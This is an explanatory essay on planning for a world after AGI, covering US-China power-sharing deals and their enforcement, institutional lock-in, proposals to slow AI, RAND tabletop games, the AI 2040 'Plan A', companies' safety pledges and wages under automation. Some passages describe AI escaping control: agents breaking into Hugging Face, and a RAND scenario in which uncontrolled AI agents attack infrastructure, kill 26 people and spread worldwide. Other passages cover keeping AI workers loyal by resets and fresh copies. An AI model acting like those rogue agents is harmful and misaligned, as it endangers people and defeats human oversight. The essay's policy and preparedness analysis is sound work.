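The two governments have reason to make a deal early because the gains from one can shrink as they learn who is likely to win. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year both governments will learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. A deal now would give them 9,800 units to bargain over, compared with 6,016 in a year, whichever is ahead. The paper's appendix proves that the expected gain never rises with time, whatever the starting odds. A government that is already ahead might want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share for signing now, and both will still do better than if they had waited.

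### How much depends on the assumptions?

Most of the gain depends on assuming that value rises with the logarithm of resources. A government that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and reject the equal split. Under milder risk aversion, in which value rises with the square root of resources, the gamble is worth about 2,550 units to each side. That leaves roughly 4,900 units to bargain over, half as much as before. Most citizens would probably be very cautious about such a bet, but leaders sign the treaties, and a leader who dreams of ruling the world might be less cautious.

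A deal can also fail if both governments are overconfident. With logarithmic utility, both will accept an equal split of the 10,000 units even if each puts its own chance of winning at 90%. But if each puts its chance at 95%, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and there aren't enough to share. With square-root utility, the equal split fails once each puts its own chance above about 70%. So the case for a deal is strong if both governments are very afraid of losing, but fragile if they are only moderately afraid and both think they are ahead.

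The real odds may not be close to even. Avi Parrack, another researcher published by Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but nobody knows how to turn that into a probability of winning. In the example, a US government that was 90% sure of winning should still prefer an equal split to the race, although it would probably bargain for more.

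Enforcement is a more serious problem. Suppose the two governments sign, and a few years later the United States becomes certain that it could win outright. It can keep its 5,000 units or break its promise and take all 10,000. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't deter a government that is about to dominate everyone else. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests several remedies:

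- The two powers could grow in step, with each able to punish small violations by the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed a similar logic. It limited defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less reason to cheat.
- They could sign for a limited period and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign. However, both sides might race to be the stronger one when the term ran out.
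- They could build AI systems that enforce the terms even against the government that built them, or a joint military force that such systems control.

The AI-based remedies require each side to verify what the other's systems would really do, which nobody can yet do reliably. The deal has to be made while the outcome is still uncertain, and that may be before the technology to enforce it exists. The paper's outlook on whether enforcement is possible is still "more hopeful than not". That seems optimistic for a treaty that divides up the whole future, but less so for one that covers only certain resources for 20 years.

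### Would an early agreement still make sense later?

Even a government that meant to keep its promise might not know what the promise required. Ordinary contracts have this problem on a small scale. A shop might rent a neon sign for ten years, and then a wartime blackout makes the sign useless. The shop would have signed a different contract if it had foreseen the war.

Advanced AI makes it much harder to write agreements that will still work in the future. People writing an agreement today don't know which future will occur and can't list all the possible ones. The actual future may be so unfamiliar that the agreement's wording no longer fits it. For example, a treaty that divided territory and oil would settle very little if wealth came to depend on sunlight and computer chips.

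Contract law offers a partial solution to the risk that precise terms will become meaningless. The parties leave some decisions for later but agree now on who will make them and by what standard. For example, rival countries could agree by treaty to divide fairly whatever resources turn out to be valuable, and name a tribunal to decide what is fair. But flexible terms favour the stronger party. A country that had become far more powerful than its rival could pressure the tribunal, or claim that circumstances had changed too much for the treaty to apply.

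Individuals could also make early deals, such as selling part of their claim on future wealth in return for security now. Such deals could go badly, as similar ones did in Russia in the 1990s. The government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold them almost at once for very little, while a few insiders became enormously rich. After AGI, people who made the same mistake might have no wages to help them recover. The Forethought paper therefore considers capping how much anyone can stake, perhaps at 10% of their future claim, and letting a trusted later AI cancel deals that were unwise when people made them.

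### How AGI could make institutions last

A bad early decision would matter less if the institutions behind it soon collapsed, as most have in the past. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. Governments also change when their leaders die, when new technology favours new ideas, or when their own soldiers turn against them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI could make institutions far more durable.

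To last, an institution would first have to preserve its values. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its founders would have thought about things the founders never imagined. An AGI that had talked with the founders at length could answer such questions in detail, and people could store it without losing any information. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong about 3 times in a million, and among five about once in 100 million. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep copies in many places.

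The institution would also have to keep its AI workers loyal. They would need to learn new facts to do their jobs, and learning might gradually change their values. Before an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also reset workers regularly or have many of them vote.

Finally, the institution would have to survive threats from inside and outside. Loyal AI soldiers wouldn't mutiny, and AI leaders wouldn't age. If the institution had no serious military rival, it could use surveillance to stop one from emerging. Finnveden and colleagues think it could survive even a disaster that blocked sunlight for several years, provided it had other sources of energy.

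They conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to build such an institution, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth, since it could halt technological progress. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, unless it met aliens.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is possible, not that it is likely. They admit they can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people stopped ageing. Immortal rulers alone would therefore change little, and the argument depends mostly on AI's ability to suppress rebels and rivals. But an autocracy that lasted two hundred years would still be a disaster, and it would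 require much less from the technology than one that lasted a million.

### Leaving the big decisions for later

Some alignment researchers think people should make as few permanent decisions as possible until the immediate danger from AI has passed. In their view, if a small group had to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe, it should then hand the larger questions over to a process that leaves room for moral progress. The Romans, for example, accepted slavery, and few people today would want to live by rules they had made permanent.

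The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a well-known version of this idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of destroying itself is low and stays low. It would then take its time to deliberate about what to do with the universe, which Ord calls the long reflection. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such a society might still end up with very stable values. If people became more confident in their views over hundreds of years, they would become less likely to change them, even if they never voted to lock anything in.

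But a long reflection would need someone to stop any country or company from racing ahead while everyone else was thinking. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Setting one up would itself be an enormous early decision. Some people would also not want to leave every question open. Someone who thinks the worst kinds of torture must never happen again may prefer a permanent ban to centuries of debate.

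Waiting could also make agreement harder if the example of the two powers is even roughly right, because by the end of a long reflection everyone would know who had won, and the winner would have less reason to share. But the case for waiting and the case for early agreements conflict less than they seem to, since an agreement that leaves both the United States and China with a share of the future keeps more options open than an outright victory for either. Early agreements are easier to defend when they prevent any one group from deciding for everyone than when they settle what the future should contain.

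### Slowing AI to gain time

If preparation takes years, people can start sooner or try to delay the most powerful AI. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they fear that AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it, and they think society may need "the option to buy time".

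According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, but does not call for a pause. The signatories say the world doesn't have these tools yet (Fortune, 2026). They want governments involved because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains, many in the industry think a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can risk slowing down alone.

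The US government has already shown that it can delay releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such delays give less time to prepare than they seem to, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have done far more damage if they had been more capable. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if companies used the time to advance alignment (quoted in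 The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

Amodei would use the extra time mainly for alignment, testing and research into what happens inside AI models. Two years would allow many experiments but might not be enough to negotiate a single major treaty, so a slowdown that long would help much more with alignment than with the other problems on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list.

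The two governments whose agreement matters most did not welcome the idea. According to the commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how one measures the lead. Parrack thinks it probably could, because once AI automates research, the country's advantage in computing power would give it faster research and far more AI workers. He worries more about bad combinations, such as a slowdown while export controls on chips are failing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than any American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very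 hard to negotiate a deal with China. A lead in computing power should survive a pause of a year or two, but China could build its own chips over a decade, so Lifland is probably right that a long slowdown needs an international agreement.

Companies have so far offered much less. In a follow-up essay on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. He called this an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little it was. He supposes that the critical level of AI is six generations away once self-improvement takes off. The waiting periods would then total 84 days, and Anthropic could use its older models for the same research in the meantime.

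Some economists doubt that slower progress is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that speeding up technology in general usually lowers the total risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 1% risk of disaster each year until someone invents a defence. If the defence takes 20 years, the total risk is about 18%. If faster progress cuts that to 10 years, the risk falls to just under 10%. Richer societies also spend more on safety. But their argument is about all technology speeding up together, and they allow for exceptions where acceleration itself adds to the danger. AI may well be such an exception, because much of the worry is that people won't have time to test each system before it helps build the next.

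One way MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest lowering the peak speed of an intelligence explosion is to start it earlier. If companies found the easy software improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to find quickly later, and the explosion would be more spread out. That might give people more time to react during the explosion, but it would leave them less time to prepare beforehand, for example by finishing treaty negotiations.

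### Planning without a date

Waiting makes sense only while it is still possible to act later. AEI's *The value of waiting* compares holding off on new AI laws to what investors call a real option, the right to do something later without any obligation to do it. A government that waits can see where problems arise and avoid writing rules for problems that never appear. This is a reasonable argument for ordinary policy such as laws on chatbots, which a later parliament can still pass, but it doesn't apply to a power-sharing deal, which has to be made before the race is over.

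Ord applies similar reasoning to forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI roughly as a system that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. In August 2026 he told Robert Wiblin that he still couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as if it won't. Ord doesn't expect the uncertainty to clear up until the change is already happening, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible.

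Ord wants governments to prepare more for AI that arrives soon, because the world would be least ready for it then. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. By the same reasoning, a treaty that took 12 years to negotiate from 2026 would have about an even chance of being ready in time. That may be worth attempting if it would do enough good, although Ord adds that work done now is more valuable because few people are doing it.

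Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive also affects what is worth preparing. If it comes in 2028, the US president will probably be the same as now, and the leading companies much the same. Ord thinks that by 2035 a financial crash might have wiped out today's leading companies, and export controls might have backfired by pushing China to build a better chip industry. Detailed rules for today's companies would then be of little use. People who had spent the time learning to negotiate with China or inspect AI systems would be useful on either date.

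## Which organisations plan for a world after AGI, and what have they produced?

Planning for a world after AGI is still a small field. Forethought writes research papers, David Duvenaud and his colleagues hold workshops, RAND runs simulated crises for officials, and the AI Futures Project has published a year-by-year plan to 2040. AI companies also publish safety plans, but these are mostly about keeping their own systems under control. The planners disagree most about whether governments can control how fast AI improves.

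### Forethought and the shortage of people

Forethought has produced many of the arguments in this field, including the estimate of a century of progress within a decade, the analysis of AI-enabled coups and the case for an early deal between the United States and China. William MacAskill wants many more people to work on such questions. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argues that the problems AGI raises beyond alignment and engineered pandemics are together at least as important as those two, and that almost nobody is working on some of them.

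Part of the reason is money. A talented graduate who wants to work on alignment can apply to several training fellowships, and some AI companies might then offer starting pay of about $1 million a year, including shares. The other problems have hardly any fellowships, and people who campaign in public earn far less and get a lot more hate. MacAskill suggests that about 15% of people in the effective altruism movement should work mainly outside its established causes, rising to 30% or more over time. He would like half of them to consider moving into these areas within a few years.

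He doesn't want them all to move at once, because there are too few organisations to employ them. He expects most people to follow other careers for now and switch when the field is ready. He compares the field today to work on AI takeover around 2014. But if transformative AI arrives within five years, many of those people will have waited too long.

AI might fill part of the gap. Once it can do a job, an organisation can hire as much AI labour as it can pay for, and MacAskill expects rising share prices at AI companies to lead to billions of dollars in new donations. He thinks the harder problem will be knowing how to use the money and labour. The greatest need would then be for a fairly small number of people who can turn a vague worry, such as the rights of AI systems, into specific questions that others (or AIs) can work on.

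### Three workshops

Duvenaud and his colleagues held their first workshop on 14 July 2025, with support from the Schwartz Reisman Institute. They invited selected researchers, officials and funders. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, made one of the more concrete proposals. He suggested flooding the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models would learn to behave the same way.

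Duvenaud wrote afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

Both halves of that plan could fail. Leaders might ignore the AI's advice, and a retired bus driver who lived on shares in AI companies would depend on the government to keep honouring her claim even though it no longer needed her. Duvenaud was giving his own opinion, not a conclusion the participants had agreed on. He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

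The second workshop took place in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Its planned speakers included Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. One participant thought there had been fairly little specific discussion of the economics and politics of life after AGI, mostly because it is nobody's job to think about them. That fits MacAskill's complaint about the lack of careers in the field.

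The organisers chose three themes for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026: political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change. According to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they wanted to discuss what it would mean for AIs to be independent economic actors, and where values will come from once humans aren't the only source of ideas. The planned talks also came closer to offering proposals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future", and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI".

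### How RAND's games work

RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) take a more pessimistic view of government in *Infinite Potential*. They doubt that the United States will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because its effects are too uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want officials to have plans and equipment ready before one happens.

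To find out what officials would need, RAND runs tabletop games in which invited players respond to an invented crisis. A game usually has 10 to 16 players and lasts two hours. In many, the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. They hear a briefing and discuss what to do, then get a second one in which the crisis has usually worsened. The scenarios are set only 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. RAND's researchers have run hundreds of these games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

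RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic disruption covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also pointed out that income tax would bring in less just as demand for public spending rose. Many worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. Players found the rivalry with China hard to resolve, because adopting AI faster could cause more unrest at home but slowing down could mean losing ground abroad.

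RAND recommends emergency spending that lawmakers approve in advance and that starts automatically when job losses pass a set level. It also wants the government to be able to test advanced AI itself instead of relying on what companies report, and to try out policies such as shorter working weeks before it needs them.

### A crisis with no known culprit

In the spring of 2025, Smith and colleagues ran four games about losing control of AI. In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

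The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks before the AI spread. The United States could hardly do both, so players in all four games wanted faster ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

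Players found other gaps. They wanted to shut down the most dangerous robots and vehicles without switching off everything, but they weren't sure the government could. They also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model. Many of those experts work for AI companies, which is a problem if the rogue AI came from one of them. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI knew the most about the agents but was also responsible for them.

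### What a game can show

Richard Girven, who works on the games, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness" (Girven). The games are quite good for that. If experienced officials want to shut down certain machines during a game and nobody in the room knows how, the officials have found a real gap, however unlikely the scenario is.

The games are much less informative about what AGI would do to the economy. Players who are told that AGI has caused an economic crisis will naturally worry about unemployment, and the designers usually make the crisis worse halfway through. Agreement across the 26 games also isn't 26 separate pieces of evidence, because the games share scenarios and draw on similar people. Another RAND report also covers 26 games, from June 2025 to February 2026, but the two reports share a scenario on business and civil society, so their totals can't safely be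 added together.

The players' reactions in the loss-of-control games may be a poor guide to those of a real cabinet, especially one that distrusts experts. Smith and colleagues looked for officials whose work involved AI or national security, then added people whom earlier invitees or RAND's experts had recommended. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations. In one game, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts, and only one had worked in government. In the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and its staff then checked the results.

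A useful next step would be to give some groups a ready-made response plan and others none, then compare their decisions. That would start to show whether RAND's recommended plans help.

### Riding out the race

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy deals with the rivalry that the players couldn't resolve. It puts resilience and avoiding war ahead of winning the race to AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) does not propose slowing the race either.

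The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their weapons on the ground, which gave them a reason to fire early in a crisis. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike. Either side could then "ride out" an attack and decide afterwards how to respond, so a false alarm was less likely to start a war. Frelinger and Mueller want a similar margin of safety for AI, in which the AI industry could withstand sabotage and the armed forces could counter new AI weapons.

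In a RAND podcast, the speakers compared the race to shooting rapids on an unmapped river. They argued that technology supplies most of the force and governments can do little about its speed, so governments should concentrate on keeping the boat upright.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a missile in a submarine stays useful for decades, while a defence against this year's AI may not work against next year's. Resilience would need constant renewal, perhaps as fast as AI progresses. It would still help in many situations, and it doesn't require China's consent, which is a big advantage over any treaty.

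### Plan A

The AI Futures Project thinks governments can control how fast AI develops. Its researchers, led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, are best known for *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which describes what they think should happen instead rather than what they forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

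The plan depends on an agreement to regulate AI jointly. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this an old and simple idea, essentially arms control, that the team has tried to work out in practical detail. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the details in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, and inspectors from both sides would check that the chips went only to licensed buyers.
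2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records can help to locate the rest. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop, would show each government what the other was doing.

China would have reasons to agree. Its leaders may share the fear of losing control, and a country that is behind in AI development could gain from an agreement that leaves no one ahead.

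The team doesn't propose going much slower, because it expects the agreement to fail eventually. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Chips and training methods also improve, so a dangerous system that needs a vast data centre today may one day run on equipment a university could own, where inspectors would have little chance of finding it.

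The team estimates that a secret project using only the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The chips that inspectors can see would have about 66 times the computing power of the hidden ones, so a calculation that took two months on the visible chips would take almost 11 years on the hidden ones. If inspectors missed 5% instead, it would take about three years. Most of the safety margin therefore depends on the 1.5% estimate, which nobody has tested.

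Even on this slower path, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team wants to use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, while keeping its steps reversible.

### Would the agreement hold?

Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", meaning each side would be safe even if it expected the other to cheat. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the governments would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and whoever settled disputes. Monitoring can reveal a violation, but it can't give a new president or a country that has pulled ahead a reason to stay in the deal. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary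 verification systems don't exist yet.

He is right that "trustless" is an overstatement. His point about staying in the deal is less damaging, because the agreement only has to last a decade or so for the plan to work. Some arms treaties have lasted longer, although none limited a technology this valuable.

Others doubt that China would keep to the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations. The AI Futures Project answers that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning, so it wouldn't be worth attempting. One reader objected that China could gain from a secret project even if it failed, as long as the agreement slowed the United States in the meantime.

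Whether a 10% chance is worth taking depends on what happens to a country caught cheating. In Forethought's example of a prize of 10,000 units, an honest country gets 5,000. Suppose a cheat has a 10% chance of taking everything, and otherwise both countries return to an even race, worth about 5,000 units on average to each. Cheating then yields 5,500 units on average, so a government that values every unit equally would cheat. A government with logarithmic utility would still keep the agreement, because its expected utility is 3.7 if it does and 2.2 if it cheats. The agreement therefore holds only if leaders are very cautious or the punishment is worse than returning to the race.

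Another objection is that controlling chips wouldn't help if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. A commenter on the scenario wanted governments to restrict what AI researchers can publish and even what they can tell each other. The reply was that the plan already includes serious efforts to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Secrecy also might not protect the deal, because if both governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

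Some of the plan's supporters would slow AI development further. One, who worked on the plan, prefers to limit the total supply of chips, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years. The authors also describe a "Plan S", which aims for a longer delay, and concede that it might be even better than Plan A. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a much smaller step, "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest but vital. Such an arrangement is far easier to start, but it's unlikely to delay superintelligence by ten years.

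Plan A and AGI Rideout therefore rest on opposite judgements about whether governments can control the speed of AI. If governments can do so because only a few factories make the chips, Frelinger and Mueller are too resigned to the race. But even supporters of Plan A expect the agreement to break down one day, and a country would then need the resilience that RAND recommends.

### What the AI companies have produced

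Google DeepMind advertised for a post-AGI researcher in 2025, and several of its staff were on the speaker list for that year's San Diego workshop. But most of what the leading companies have published concerns the safety of their systems. In its main technical paper on AGI safety, from April 2025, Google DeepMind named four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks, such as gradual disempowerment, arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, even if none of them is at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

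In 2023, Anthropic described three possible futures that differ in how hard alignment turns out to be, and made evaluating AI's effects on society one of its six long-term research areas. OpenAI now regards AGI as a stage in continuous progress rather than a single decisive moment. It wants the benefits to be "widely and fairly shared" and has published proposals for the economy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives an outside view of these efforts. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to early June 2026. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F.

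Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That doesn't explain all the failures, since Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered and still got an F. A stronger objection to the grades is that several reviewers are well known for their concern about AI risk and may grade harshly. One of them, Krueger, was due to speak in Berkeley about pausing AGI.

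The index's factual findings don't depend on how strict the reviewers are. The Future of Life Institute recorded in its evidence for the previous edition that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all committed to pausing if their safeguards proved inadequate. By July 2026, all three had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute had also found no explicit strategy from any of them for keeping AGI aligned or under control, and no company had published a plan that quantified the risk of failure.

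Those strategies concern only alignment and control. A company could publish an excellent one without knowing how people would earn a living or keep political power after AGI.

### Does planning make AGI look inevitable?

Some critics think this whole field helps to sell AI. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) defines "deep hype" as exaggerated promises about a distant and vague future. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints buyers, but a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date is almost impossible to check, so it can attract money for years. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this benefits venture capitalists and supports a political programme in which democratic regulation looks obsolete and private companies take charge of humanity's future.

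The paper is mainly about company leaders and investors, but part of its argument applies to planners too. Scenarios make a technology that doesn't exist yet seem familiar, and people may start to treat it as a fact. Officials who spend an afternoon responding to an imaginary AGI may leave more convinced that AI companies can build one, and those companies have a commercial interest in that belief.

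Some planners do write as if AGI were certain to arrive. The Schwartz Reisman Institute claimed in its account of the first workshop that the question is "no longer whether such a future will arrive". Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an introduction to RAND's work, expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and armies whether or not it becomes AGI. Frelinger and Mueller's river metaphor also makes the pace of AI look outside anyone's control, although companies choose how much to spend on AI.

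RAND holds that preparing for AGI doesn't require believing that it will happen. In its reports, RAND calls AGI hypothetical, and it recommends making plans because nobody knows what form AGI might take.

The charge that planning serves the companies selling AI is weaker against proposals that would cost them money. Plan A would not make regulation obsolete, since inspectors would watch every large data centre and companies would have to wait until 2040 for superintelligence. Such plans could still raise share prices by making AI sound very powerful, but investors who took Plan A seriously would also have to expect strict limits on the companies. Some of the claims are also easy to check. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not act, and its credibility will suffer if 2030 passes uneventfully.

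Belsunces Gonçalves makes a stronger case for the links between planners and longtermism, the view that the distant future should be a central moral concern. MacAskill is a leading longtermist, and RAND's donors include Open Philanthropy and Longview, which also fund work on the long-term future. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, people who share funders and a philosophy may neglect the same problems, such as the harm that AI already does. More planners from outside this circle, including trade unionists and people from poorer countries, would help.

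### Do the conferences reassure people too much?

Duvenaud hoped his first workshop would make more people realise that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision", but feared it would make it "seem like experts are calmly handling the situation".

Some evidence suggests he was right to worry. After the December workshop, one of the organisers observed that people seemed to have become less pessimistic mainly because they saw others working hard on the problem. A reader found this surprising, since hard work is very weak evidence of whether anyone will succeed.

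Duvenaud answers that a conference called "there is no plan, should we freak out more?" would attract little attention and achieve little. He would rather bring several disciplines together, identify where they disagree and build a new field of research. Alexander hopes Plan A will set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes to ban data centres or retrain workers, voters can ask where the policy leads and whether it is better than Plan A.

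That would require people outside the field to read it. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, so a strange scenario can reach powerful people. One reader in a forum thread about *AI 2040* still doubted that something so strange would persuade politicians. A vivid account of a good outcome could also reassure them, so it is even more important that planners state plainly which parts of their plans don't work yet, as Duvenaud did well in his summary of the first workshop.

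## How could people keep an income and a political voice?

Most people live on wages, their own or a relative's, so whether they will need another source of income depends on what happens to wages once machines can perform every task. People may still be paid something for work a machine can do, because the machine costs money to build and run, and its owner may have a more profitable use for it.

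### What would happen to wages?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), divides human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Walking over rough ground, which people find easy, needs far more computation than adding up numbers. As AI improves, machines can do tasks that need more and more computation.

Early automation raises wages in this model, because the tasks depend on one another. A restaurant with robot cooks can serve more meals, so each waiter becomes more valuable. But the human cooks need new jobs, and displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

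The fall can be sudden. With ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and the degree of dependence between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage is:

w = (1 − Φ)² ÷ [Φ²/10 + (1 − Φ)²]²

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and a wage of 1 is what workers would earn with no automation. The wage is 3.3 when machines can do half the tasks and peaks at about 4.7 when they can do 70%. It falls to 1.2 at 90% and stays at 1 from about 91% onwards.

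This calculation holds the amount of machinery fixed. In practice, automation makes machinery more profitable, so people build more of it, and the workers who do the remaining tasks become scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how well investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the stock of machinery eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. If they take over 9%, wages grow by 18% a year, the fastest rate possible. At an automation rate of 15%, wages grow by only 6% a year, and at rates above 18% they collapse.

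All this assumes that some human tasks will always be too complex for machines. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year |
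| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some stay out of reach | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the model's starting values, the collapse leaves wages at about 36% of their initial level, while the economy grows by 18% a year. Wages could recover if AI also automated research, because better technology would make everyone's work more productive. Scarce land or minerals would hold wages down. When these resources account for 10% of output in the model, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual.

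In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects people to keep earning wages after AGI, but he expects those wages to shrink toward zero as a share of total income. He distinguishes essential work, such as energy production, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work the economy can grow without, such as live performance. In his account, machines eventually take on all the essential work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep doing some of the other work because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

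The cost of computing limits what people can earn for work that AI can do. If an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping with $15 worth of computing, no firm will pay a bookkeeper more than $15 for it. Adding more computers makes the economy larger but doesn't make the bookkeeper's hour more valuable. This limit could take a while to matter. Restrepo cites estimates of at least 10¹⁶ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, the world's 8.2 billion people would still have about 80,000 times the computing power of its machines. But he also cites an estimate that machines could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

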